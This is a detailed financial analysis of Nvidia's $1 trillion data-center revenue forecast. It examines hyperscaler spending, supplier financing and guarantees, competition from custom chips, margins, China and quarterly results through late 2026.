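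These companies are very profitable, and for years they paid for their data centers out of their own cash flow. That is becoming harder. Free cash flow has fallen quickly for the four combined:

| Twelve months to | Free cash flow |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $209 billion |
| June 2026 | $151 billion |
| September 2026 | $62 billion |

Another drop as large as the latest one would take the total below zero. In the third quarter alone, Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow. Google's was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of inventory for its own chip business.

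Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent roughly $640 billion over the latest twelve months, so their operating cash flow, the cash a business produces before capital spending, must have been about $700 billion. The actual cash flow was probably a little lower, because his spending totals include finance leases, which companies pay off over several years. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Their operating cash flow would have to grow by more than 40% to cover that without outside money.

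If Nvidia's customers don't generate enough cash to cover their spending, they must use savings, borrow or sell shares. Some of the borrowing is done through leases. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, about $8 billion, and to lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply the remaining $33 billion. Google reported $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun, in addition to $924 billion of future purchase commitments.

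Commitments of that size make customers less likely to stop spending suddenly, which is good for Nvidia in the short run. They also leave customers less room to adjust if AI revenue disappoints. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." He is probably right about 2027, since Amazon is large and has many other businesses. It is much less certain how many years of spending at that level its shareholders would accept.

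### From chip orders to AI revenue

Doubts about Nvidia's sales start with its customers' capital spending. The four companies spent about $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's equipment in nearly the same months, so very roughly 29 cents of each dollar went to Nvidia. If customers cut all their capital spending by 10%, Nvidia would lose about $6 billion a quarter, or 6% of its data-center revenue. It could lose more, because a company with a half-finished building usually has to finish it but can still order fewer chips.

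The companies have to earn enough from their capital spending to cover depreciation and give investors a return. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which it generally depreciates over six years, and 35% on data centers, which it depreciates over seven to 40. If all four companies divide their spending that way and their buildings last 20 years, the $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026 will add about $92 billion a year in depreciation. A 10% return for investors would add $73 billion in the first year, bringing the total for that year to about $165 billion before electricity and staff. Their 2027 spending will add a larger amount.

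Not all of that has to come from selling AI. The spending includes Amazon's warehouses, and AI also improves advertising and other existing businesses, though it is hard to measure by how much. Cloud companies also rent out much of the new computing capacity, and Kress said the industry had more than $2 trillion of cloud contracts still to fulfill. But those contracts depend on customers being able to pay, and AI labs are some of the biggest customers.

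OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI calculates this figure from current subscriptions and projected usage fees, not from a full year's sales. The figure was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Nvidia sells more than $100 billion of data-center equipment in a single quarter.

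OpenAI also lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest quarter. At $50 billion a year, its quarterly revenue would be $12.5 billion, so it was spending more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its operating losses since its founding total less than OpenAI's in that quarter, and it raised $81 billion when it went public in November.

For now, investors cover much of the gap between what computing costs and what AI earns. Kress said in August that venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that companies spend roughly 70% of such money on computing. She rightly offered this as evidence of demand, but about $280 billion of that demand depends on investors continuing to pay, and only indirectly on what AI's users pay.

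### Huang's reply

Huang argued that a shortage of computing limits AI companies' revenue, so spending on it pays for itself. In March he said he wished OpenAI and Anthropic were public companies so that investors could "see what I see", which was revenue rising by $1 billion or $2 billion a week. In August he said that hyperscalers' revenue and earnings rise when they install Nvidia's systems, and that labs would make more money if they had more computing.

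The hyperscalers' results support part of this. Kress said their revenue growth had accelerated and their margins had widened as they installed more GPUs. In October, Amazon said its cloud business could grow more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. These companies would have little reason to keep ordering computing capacity if what they had stood idle.

OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with Huang's remark. He presumably meant annualized revenue, and he may have been adding the two labs together. At $1 billion a week, OpenAI alone would have added about $37 billion between his remark and the end of November, which is possible. At $2 billion a week, it would have added $74 billion, which is more than its entire revenue. Landymore attributes the later stall to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and to customers who did not increase their spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue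 growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links it to GPT-6.2, and neither explanation involves a shortage of chips.

Two flat months are weak evidence, especially after OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI also said its advertising business was growing rapidly. Anthropic may have taken some of the sales OpenAI had hoped for, in which case total demand for computing might hardly have changed. Still, the stall is a counterexample to Huang's claim that leading labs were "only limited by the amount of compute".

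He went much further at the end of the August call, saying he had heard that customers were earning back the cost of $50 billion data centers in less than a year. Each data center would have to produce more than $50 billion of profit a year, which is more than OpenAI's total revenue. Some small or well-placed projects may pay off that fast, but the industry as a whole clearly does not.

### How supplier financing works

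Supplier financing is when a company helps its customers pay for its products. The practice is old, and carmakers use it routinely. It worries investors more when the customers are young companies that lose money, because telecom-equipment makers such as Lucent lost heavily from financing such customers when the internet bubble burst around 2000.

Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the chips cost it $2.5 billion to make. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit whatever happens to the lab later. What it really gains depends on the shares:

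| | Shares rise 50% | Lab fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays for shares | –$10 billion | –$10 billion |
| Lab pays for chips | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Nvidia pays to make the chips | –$2.5 billion | –$2.5 billion |
| Final value of the shares | +$15 billion | $0 |
| Overall result | +$12.5 billion | –$2.5 billion |

Nvidia would have earned $7.5 billion from the sale without financing it. With the financing, Nvidia earns more if the lab does well, but in effect gives the chips away if the lab fails. Investors who treat the $10 billion like any other revenue miss that risk.

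Nvidia can generate a sale without spending any money at the start by guaranteeing a customer's payments. Suppose a lab wants to rent a data center for ten years at $1 billion a year, but lenders will not finance the building because they doubt the lab will last that long. Nvidia promises to pay the rent if the lab cannot. The lenders then finance the building, and the lab moves in and buys chips from Nvidia with money from other investors.

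If the lab defaults after four years, $6 billion of rent remains. Nvidia might find a new tenant at 60% of the old rent and lose only $2.4 billion. But if the lab defaults because the whole AI industry is in trouble, there may be no new tenant, and Nvidia would owe the full $6 billion while its chip sales to other customers were also falling.

In a third arrangement, for neoclouds, Nvidia agrees to pay for part of a data center's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which gives lenders a minimum income to count on. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the revenue above that minimum. Kress said Nvidia gets "paid twice" this way, once for the hardware and again from the rent.

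### What Nvidia has promised

By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion of its partners' obligations, compared with $108.5 billion a quarter earlier. Up to $105 billion of that relates to one project, an Ohio data-center campus that OpenAI will use, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia owes money only if a partner defaults and the agreement's other conditions are met. The guarantees take effect gradually as builders complete the projects, and Nvidia had paid nothing under them by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

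These are the main commitments, with the investments in labs as of August and the others as of October:

| Commitment | Amount | What Nvidia has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees | up to $118 billion | Pay if partners default |
| Leases of cloud computing and data centers | $102 billion | Rent capacity, including $32 billion directly from neoclouds |
| Investments in leading AI labs | nearly $50 billion | Already invested |
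| Purchases from suppliers | $390 billion | Buy what it needs for its own products |

The supply commitments in the last row are by far the largest item. They would hurt Nvidia if demand collapsed, but they do not support customers, so they are not evidence that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Some alarming totals include them. In August, Vivek Arya of Bank of America added up Nvidia's commitments and guarantees and got about $500 billion. Kress replied that the supply commitments were essential for building the products Nvidia expected to sell. Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, got $581 billion, including $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds that buy Nvidia's chips.

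The Ohio guarantee, at $105 billion, is large even for Nvidia. The first stage of the campus should support 4.25 gigawatts of computing, and Nvidia says it can earn about $40 billion in sales per gigawatt from its Vera Rubin systems. That would bring in $170 billion, and Nvidia could sell replacements over the site's 20 years. At a gross margin of 72%, the initial sales would produce about $122 billion in gross profit, enough to cover the full guarantee. But that profit depends on OpenAI buying the chips before it gets into financial trouble, and with money that did not come from Nvidia.

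Kress said OpenAI's existing and planned commitments amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. At $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, Nvidia would receive roughly $300 billion to $480 billion over several years. To pay for this, OpenAI would have to increase its revenue many times over or rely on investors willing to wait a long time for a return.

Most of these arrangements were unsigned or unknown when Huang gave the $1 trillion forecast. The cloud commitments that worried Goldberg in December 2025 came to $26 billion. Less than a year later, cloud and data-center leases came to $102 billion. The two figures may be defined differently, but Nvidia has taken on more of these commitments.

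### Is the money going in a circle?

Skeptical investors were already questioning Nvidia's stakes in its customers by November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Critics argue that Nvidia's support makes demand look stronger than it is. Goldberg compared the company's cloud commitments to a rebate. Tunguz, a venture capitalist at Theory Ventures, worried about the creditworthiness of the customers behind Nvidia's fastest growth. Neoclouds and other smaller buyers, which have weaker finances than hyperscalers, accounted for most of the increase in data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in July.

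Tunguz also noticed that the average time Nvidia waits for payment rose from 45 days to 60 that quarter, after hardly changing for two years. With sales of about $1 billion a day, the 15 extra days mean roughly $16 billion more credit to customers. Kress said the longer terms were for large orders from certain investment-grade customers, which credit-rating firms consider unlikely to default. If so, the jump shows that even financially strong customers wanted more time to pay, and isn't a sign of weak buyers.

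Nvidia answered the charge in August. Kress said some people would "call this circular financing" but the company saw it differently. She argued the labs had plenty of customers but lacked the long credit history that lenders want. She said independent lenders still judged each neocloud project on its merits, and Nvidia was not making loans. The nearly $50 billion it had invested in labs was a small fraction of its expected free cash flow. If a customer failed, Nvidia could move the computing to another one.

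Her point about proportion is fair, because NVIDIA could survive its guarantees even in a bad case. It earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, and at that rate less than two quarters of profit would cover the full $118 billion.

The point about independent lenders is weaker, because lenders who can rely on Nvidia's promise have less reason to worry about the project itself. Moving the computing to other customers would also work much better after one company's failure than in a general slump, when many data centers would need tenants at once. Nvidia also weakens its own case by advertising that Vera Rubin produces AI output at one thirty-fifth the cost of the strongest Blackwell systems. If that is even roughly true, older equipment will lose value quickly once computing is no longer scarce. After a week at the March conference, Constellation Research's writer thought that anyone who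 had built an AI data center a year earlier would already regret it.

Kress expected labs that need Nvidia's financial support to contribute roughly a quarter of its business in the following year. That would be more than $140 billion of revenue, based on the late-August consensus of about $570 billion for fiscal 2028. Some of those labs would have bought chips anyway, and most of the money will come from other investors. Still, by August investors could no longer treat supplier financing as minor relative to a trillion dollars of sales, as they could in March.

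Other investors have been divided over where to put their money. Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR agreed to set up financing for AI labs' data centers, and Nvidia says this will raise more than $500 billion. Gene Munster of Deepwater Management and Beth Kindig of I/O Fund also expected strong demand to last. But OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore cites. Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors had become choosier about which AI lab to fund, rather than rejecting AI labs in general.

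By November Nvidia had become more cautious too. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said it would be "disciplined & selective" in supporting neoclouds, and she wanted them to bring their own capital and buildings that already had power. Tunguz pointed out that a squeeze on neoclouds would make Nvidia more dependent on hyperscalers, which, unlike neoclouds, are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. Nvidia can take more credit risk or accept slower growth outside the hyperscalers, but either choice leaves doubt about its sales.

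### Did spending peak in 2026?

James Schneider of Goldman Sachs wrote in March that investors wanted evidence that AI spending would not peak in 2026. They have it. Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates give this path for the four largest hyperscalers:

| Quarter | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | about $114 billion |
| January–March 2026 | about $133 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about $172 billion |
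| July–September 2026 | about $210 billion |

The annual plans fell slightly in October because Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion. Other companies had been late in delivering capacity, which has little to do with demand. The plans probably understate growth in the last quarter of the year. They leave $205 billion to $225 billion for that quarter, which implies almost no growth, but Amazon's plan counts only cash, while Fitzgerald's quarterly totals include finance leases. Google and Meta both need to spend much more in the fourth quarter to meet their plans.

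Spending is also expected to grow in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar figure would be 37% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Nvidia's August figures for the top five show a faster rise of more than 60%, from nearly $800 billion to $1.3 trillion. Plans can change, but with this much construction under way and chips still in short supply, it would now take a serious shock for spending to fall in 2027.

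There is much less evidence about 2028, the year that mattered most to the share price. Amazon has agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by about July 2028, and OpenAI's commitments run through 2030. Amazon can pay for its purchases from a large and growing business, but OpenAI will need either much more revenue than it has or several more years of outside funding.

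## Why did investors doubt that Nvidia could keep its market share and profit margins?

Even when customers spend more on AI, Nvidia can lose sales to other chips or make less profit on each sale. By late 2026 there were mild signs of both. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were growing more slowly than hyperscalers' capital spending. The company also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. The strength of the competition is hard to judge while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes.

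### Why inference is easier for rivals

Nvidia's chips have dominated training, but in inference they face more competition from ordinary processors and from custom chips such as Google's, The Star reported on the day of Huang's keynote. The reason is how a language model answers a request. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in two steps:

- **Prefill** reads the request. The model can process all the tokens at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic in parallel and suits a GPU well.
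- **Decode** writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model out of its memory again.

If a model takes up 100 gigabytes and a chip can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can read the model 80 times a second. Each token requires one full reading, so a user gets at most 80 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens would use well under 1% of a modern GPU's computing capacity. An operator can avoid most of this waste by answering many users at once, because one reading of the model serves all of them, but this doesn't speed up any user's answer.

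Specialized chips can compete with Nvidia's on speed or cost when running trained models. Groq's chips produce each answer faster because they keep the model in small, very fast memory on the chip itself. Other chips are cheaper for a task that their owner runs all day in much the same form. Training methods change often, so training favors flexible chips with mature software, but a company that serves one model to hundreds of millions of users can afford to design hardware for it.

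Nvidia's high margin leaves rivals plenty of room to charge less, but chips are only part of the cost of a data center. In August, Huang put the total at about $60 billion per gigawatt, of which Nvidia could receive $40 billion, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If a hyperscaler could replace Nvidia's equipment at half the price, the total would fall to $40 billion, and the replacement would have to do at least two-thirds as much work per gigawatt to match Nvidia's cost per unit of work. Even free equipment would have to do a third as much. Where electricity is scarce, the requirement is higher because the operator also loses the revenue from the missing output.

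### Google, Amazon, Meta and AMD

Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, for about a decade. It trains its Gemini models on them and supplies them to other companies, including Anthropic. Amazon designs a chip called Trainium, which Anthropic also uses. Meta has mostly used its own chips, called MTIA, for the narrower task of choosing which posts and advertisements to show people.

Like Nvidia, AMD sells GPUs to any buyer. Beatrice Nolan reported in Oreskovic's Fortune newsletter that OpenAI agreed to take up to six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs in exchange for up to 10% of AMD's stock. The stock was in effect a large discount, which suggests how hard it is to win a big order away from Nvidia.

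These are some of the largest agreements that the companies have announced, with two of Nvidia's for comparison:

| Chips | Buyer | Size | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs | Anthropic | up to 1 million chips | October 2025 |
| Amazon's Trainium | Anthropic | nearly 500,000 chips in use | October 2025 |
| AMD's GPUs | OpenAI | up to 6 gigawatts | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's own chips, developed with Broadcom | OpenAI | 10 gigawatts | October 2025 |
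| Nvidia's GPUs | OpenAI | about 12 gigawatts, existing and planned | August 2026 |
| Nvidia's GPUs | Amazon | 2 million more chips | August 2026 |

If OpenAI fulfilled all its agreements, Nvidia would supply 12 of 28 gigawatts, or 43%. OpenAI may never have the money to install all 28, so Nvidia's actual share is uncertain, but OpenAI clearly does not plan to rely on Nvidia alone.

On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Nvidia was investing in labs that were designing competing chips, and mentioned that OpenAI had just compared its own chip, Jalapeño, favorably with Blackwell. Huang replied that many custom chips only do inference for one cloud or one service, whereas customers can use Nvidia's systems in any cloud and at every stage of AI work. He was fully confident that the labs would remain customers.

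Huang's argument is persuasive for a lab that rents computing from many providers or a data center that has to stay useful as models change. It matters less to Google, which can run its own models on its own chips in its own data centers. But Amazon's order for 2 million more Nvidia chips is good evidence for his argument, because Amazon has a successful chip of its own.

### How much share has Nvidia lost?

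Oreskovic cited a figure of 90% in March for Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, and Jay Goldberg put it at more than 80%. Such estimates depend on what they count. Many custom chips are never sold, so sales figures can miss them. Even when those chips are counted at cost, Nvidia's share of spending overstates its share of computing power. For example, if a company buys ten Nvidia chips for $40,000 each and makes ten equally powerful ones for $10,000 each, Nvidia's chips account for 80% of the spending but only half of the computing power.

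Investors may find it more useful to compare Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers with the capital spending of the four largest hyperscalers, as Fitzgerald tracked it. The sales figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and, for the two October quarters, from *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's November filing.

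| Nvidia's quarter ended | Sales to hyperscalers | Capital spending in the nearest calendar quarter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $35 billion | about $114 billion | 31% |
| April 2026 | $43 billion | about $133 billion | 32% |
| July 2026 | $49 billion | about $172 billion | 28% |
| October 2026 | $60 billion | about $210 billion | 29% |

Hyperscalers' capital spending rose by 84% over the year, while Nvidia's sales to them rose by 71%. If those sales had stayed at 31% of capital spending, Nvidia would have sold them about $5 billion more in the latest quarter.

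Custom chips probably explain some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Companies pay for land and buildings before they fill them with chips, and rising memory prices made their other servers more expensive. Some hyperscalers also rented Nvidia's chips from neoclouds, and the table leaves out those rentals. Kress said in August that sales to hyperscalers would speed up again from the January quarter, as more Vera Rubin systems became available. The trend in the table is more reliable than the level, because Nvidia's hyperscaler category may include more than these four companies.

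There is little sign that Nvidia has lost share outside the hyperscalers. Its data-center sales to all other customers nearly tripled over the year. Huang said these customers need someone to supply a complete system, so they do not buy custom chips. Their business gives Nvidia a real defense against competition, but some of them could not buy from Nvidia without its financial support.

### Nvidia's answer: the Groq racks

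At the March conference, Nvidia answered the challenge in inference by adding a decode chip to its own range. Vera Rubin chips would handle prefill and Groq's would handle decode. (The Star gives the price of the Groq license as $17 billion, less than Oreskovic's $20 billion.)

Analysts generally liked the racks. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research said that Huang used to present a new GPU and now presented about five racks of equipment. Goldman Sachs and Raymond James also welcomed the racks, while UBS was less impressed.

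Investors still had doubts in August, when C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald told Huang there was "tremendous investor focus on your inference market share". By then the racks were in full production. Kress said they generated nearly four times as many tokens per second as the next best alternative, and that Nvidia would ship them in volume later that quarter, starting with the neocloud Nebius.

Huang described a limited role for the Groq racks. They answer very quickly, but they handle less work in total and each token costs more, so they suit services that can charge a high price. He expected the "vast majority of the world's data centers" to use only Vera Rubin. Nvidia had been more optimistic in March, when it gave analysts an estimate of the opportunity that assumed Groq's chips would eventually handle a quarter of inference. The racks help Nvidia compete with rivals whose chips are faster,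 but they help much less against a hyperscaler whose chips are cheaper. To meet that challenge, Nvidia has to make Vera Rubin more productive.

Inference has also increased demand for CPUs, a market that Intel dominates. Nvidia is responding by selling its Vera CPU as a standalone product. In August Kress put demand for Nvidia's server CPUs at about $20 billion and expected revenue from them to more than double in fiscal 2028. That would be a large new business, though Nvidia's data-center revenue already exceeds $100 billion a quarter.

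### Shortages

Nvidia designs chips but depends on other companies to make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the fast memory that sits beside them, and a step called advanced packaging joins the two. A shortage at any stage can delay the finished system.

Earlier on the day of Huang's keynote, a report suggested that a shortage of next-generation memory might delay production of Rubin, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Doubles AI Demand Outlook To $1 Trillion* (2026). Much of the $1 trillion forecast depended on Rubin. Oninvest reported that Goldberg had also named supply constraints as a problem before the speech. The report had no obvious effect on the price of Nvidia's shares, which were up before the keynote.

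Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August, meeting its promise of a second-half launch. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the systems brought in $20 billion in the October quarter. This was 19% of data-center revenue, close to the 20% that Kress had forecast. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers needed about a month to put the systems into production, half the time Grace Blackwell took. If memory caused any delay, it was too short to disrupt the launch.

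Supply still limited how much Nvidia could sell. When Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028, Huang said demand was much higher, and Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%. On expected fiscal 2027 revenue of roughly $410 billion, the difference between 70% and 100% growth is more than $120 billion in sales.

James Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Huang to rank the shortages, which included electricity, buildings, memory and chip manufacturing. Huang said the whole supply chain was under strain and didn't single out one shortage. CIO Dive, a technology news site, emphasized memory, which Nvidia expects to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028.

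Customers may have exaggerated their needs, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Demand growth could therefore turn out to be below 100% once chips are easier to get. Huang's statement is credible as a description of 2026, when Nvidia was selling more each quarter, but it is weaker evidence of what customers will want after the shortage.

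A shortage of Nvidia chips could lower or raise the company's market share. A customer who can't get enough of them has a reason to try a rival's chips and adapt its software to them, and it may keep using them later. But rivals need memory and packaging too, and Nvidia has been reserving large amounts of supply. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, and then to $390 billion in October. Of the July total, $267 billion fell due by the end of fiscal 2029.

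### What a point of margin is worth

Each percentage point of gross margin on $500 billion of revenue is worth $5 billion of profit before tax, or about 17 cents per share after tax. Investors watch the margin partly as a sign of competition, because a company that has to cut prices to keep customers usually reports a lower margin.

The margin alone can mislead, however. Suppose Nvidia has $500 billion of revenue and a 75% margin, and one thing then goes wrong:

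| | Revenue | Production costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | $500 billion | $125 billion | $375 billion | 75% |
| Nvidia sells 10% fewer systems | $450 billion | $112.5 billion | $337.5 billion | 75% |
| Nvidia cuts prices by 10% | $450 billion | $125 billion | $325 billion | 72.2% |
| Production costs rise by 10% | $500 billion | $137.5 billion | $362.5 billion | 72.5% |

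If Nvidia lost a tenth of its sales, its profit would fall by $37.5 billion but its margin would not change. A price cut and a rise in costs would produce almost the same margin, but the price cut would reduce profit by four times as much. An investor who sees the margin fall to about 72% therefore needs to know whether lower prices or higher costs caused it.

### The margin record

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, almost the same as in the previous two quarters. The table's figures follow standard American accounting rules and are slightly lower in some quarters than the adjusted figures analysts often quote.

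| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Quarter ended April 2025 | 60.5% |
| Quarter ended July 2025 | 72.4% |
| Quarter ended October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Quarter ended April 2026 | 74.9% |
| Quarter ended July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter ended October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter ending January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% |
| Fiscal 2028 (August forecast) | 72–73% |

The low figure in April 2025 reflects a $4.5 billion charge for chips Nvidia had intended for China. Margins then recovered as customers moved to Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of Blackwell. In November 2025 Kress warned that costs were rising but said Nvidia was working to hold margins in the mid-seventies, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Nvidia managed that through October 2026. By August, though, memory prices had risen more than the company expected, and Kress lowered its forecasts.

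Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* called the change the "only blemish" in the August results. Reports differ on what analysts had expected. S&P Global (2026) described the 74% forecast for the October quarter as below consensus, but Melissa Otto, who leads the firm's Visible Alpha research, told Gerut that the market had expected 72.6%. The actual result was higher than both figures.

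The expected decline in gross margin comes from higher costs. Nvidia has been raising its prices, not cutting them as it would if rivals were forcing it to compete on price. Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial put the increases at about 15%, and Kress said some would take effect at the start of fiscal 2028. If every price rose by 15%, Nvidia's gross profit on each system would rise by about 11% even if the margin fell from 75% to 72.5%.

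Birmingham thought the increases were dangerous while customers did not know what return they would earn on AI. The increases also make custom chips more attractive, although designers of those chips have to pay for memory too. John Belton of Gabelli Funds thought Nvidia had probably protected itself by agreeing on memory prices early. Fixed prices help Nvidia while memory prices keep rising, but if memory prices fell, Nvidia could end up paying more than its rivals.

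The shortage makes it easier for Nvidia to pass on costs, so its 2026 margins are weak evidence of how much it could charge if there were enough chips. Investors who valued the shares on profits in 2028 and later had reason to worry even while the reported margin stayed near 75%.

### China

Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast presumably excludes sales of data-center computing chips in China. The October 2025 forecast of $500 billion excluded the country, and Huang said the March forecast kept the same scope. Nvidia also assumed no such sales in its November forecast for the January quarter.

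China had once looked like a much larger market. In August 2025 analysts asked about the opportunity there, which Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* put at $50 billion for that year. But American export controls had already stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and led to the $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia calculated that its adjusted margin for the quarter would have been 71.3% without the charge, instead of 61.0%. In November 2025 Kress said that large orders from China had never materialized, partly because of politics and partly because of growing competition there.

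In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia shipped some Hopper chips to China under American licenses. These sales made up less than 1% of data-center revenue, or under $900 million, and reduced its overall margin. The United States announced further export controls in the fall, which the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) listed among the uncertainties about Nvidia's November results.

Leaving China out makes the forecasts safer, because Nvidia can meet them without a change in policy from either government. If sales to China resumed, they would add revenue, though perhaps at a lower margin than the rest of the business. Chinese chipmakers remain a competitive risk, because they can sell to a large home market with little competition from Nvidia and could use the earnings to help develop chips that compete with Nvidia's in other countries.

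## Have sales and the share price borne the forecast out?

Nvidia's sales have run well ahead of Huang's forecast. If the company meets its own latest guidance, Blackwell and Rubin will bring in about $1.2 trillion by January 2028. The total would come close to $1 trillion even if sales stopped growing in January 2027. But the shares closed at about $139 on December 4, 2026, 24% below their price on the day of the keynote. They were well above the keynote-day price until early November, when a scandal led to Huang's resignation, and they kept falling in December even though the board had brought him back.

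### Three quarters of results

Nvidia has reported three quarters since the keynote and beat both its own guidance and the consensus in each. The revenue figures in the table come from the company's releases. The consensus figures come from Otto (2026) for the first quarter, Otto's August preview for the second, and Oreskovic's *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (2026) for the last two.

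| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | Nvidia's guidance | Consensus | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (ended April) | $78 billion | $78.5 billion | $81.6 billion | 85% |
| Second (ended July) | $91 billion | $92.2 billion | $96.2 billion | 106% |
| Third (ended October) | $108 billion | $109 billion | $115.8 billion | 103% |
| Fourth (ending January) | $130 billion | $125 billion | – | 91% if it meets guidance |
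| Full year | – | – | about $424 billion | 96% |

The full-year figure is probably low because it uses Nvidia's guidance for the fourth quarter, and Nvidia beat its guidance by 4.6%, 5.7% and 7.2% in the first three quarters. If it beats guidance by a similar margin in the fourth, revenue would be $136 billion to $139 billion for the quarter and $430 billion or a little more for the year.

In March, when fiscal 2027 had already begun, analysts' consensus for the year's sales was between $352 billion and $369 billion, depending on the provider. That was at least $55 billion too low. Investors had also worried that growth was slowing, but it rose from 65% to about 96% in fiscal 2027.

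### The growth forecast for fiscal 2028

Nvidia had never forecast a full year ahead until August 26, when it said revenue would grow about 70% in fiscal 2028. Gerut calculated that this meant $690 billion to $700 billion, over $100 billion more than analysts had been modeling. In November, Nvidia raised the growth rate to 75%:

$423.6 billion × 1.75 = $741 billion

That is more than $40 billion above the August figure. About half of the increase comes from the higher growth rate and half from a larger fiscal 2027 base.

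The new figure of $741 billion in total revenue is 63% above the $456 billion that analysts expected for 2027 at the time of the keynote. It is also far above what Huang's forecast seemed to imply. The $1 trillion left about $510 billion of data-center revenue for 2027, but the new figure implies about $709 billion, if Nvidia's other businesses keep bringing in roughly $8 billion a quarter.

A forecast for a year that has not started is much weaker evidence than reported sales. Nvidia has a good record with quarterly guidance but no record with annual guidance, and it expects about a quarter of its business to come from labs that need its financial support. Still, if fiscal 2028 revenue were a third below the forecast, it would be about $494 billion, which is above the March consensus.

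### Where the $1 trillion stands

Nvidia did not raise the $1 trillion figure in May. According to EarningsBeat, management said it had full confidence in that amount of Blackwell and Rubin revenue from 2025 through calendar 2027. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* reported that Huang, asked what might add to that total, named a growing share of the computing behind the leading AI models and sales of stand-alone Vera processors, which he expected to bring in $20 billion that year. The August growth forecast was more useful to investors because it covered the whole company and a single year.

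Progress toward the trillion has to be estimated. Analysts' product forecasts are still not useful for this, since in August the Visible Alpha consensus for Blackwell and Rubin added up to only $267 billion through January 2027. A better method is to start with data-center revenue and subtract the main products that Huang left out of the forecast. For fiscal 2026, these are mostly Hopper chips, which the Wells Fargo figures suggest were worth about $34 billion. For later years, they are mostly stand-alone processors, whose sales Nvidia expects to more than double in fiscal 2028.

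| Fiscal year | Data-center revenue | Excluded products | Blackwell and Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $194 billion | about $34 billion | about $160 billion |
| 2027 (with fourth-quarter guidance) | about $394 billion | about $20 billion | about $374 billion |
| 2028 (with the 75% forecast) | about $709 billion | at least $40 billion | up to $669 billion |
| Total | about $1,297 billion | at least $94 billion | about $1,200 billion |

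By late October 2026, the running total was between $410 billion and $430 billion, more than 40% of the $1 trillion forecast, with 14 months left.

Nvidia no longer needs much growth to meet the forecast. If quarterly data-center revenue stayed at the roughly $122 billion that the company's guidance implies for the January quarter, a year's revenue would be $488 billion, or about $448 billion without the processors. That would bring the three-year total to $982 billion. If January-quarter revenue beat guidance by the usual margin, the total would pass $1 trillion.

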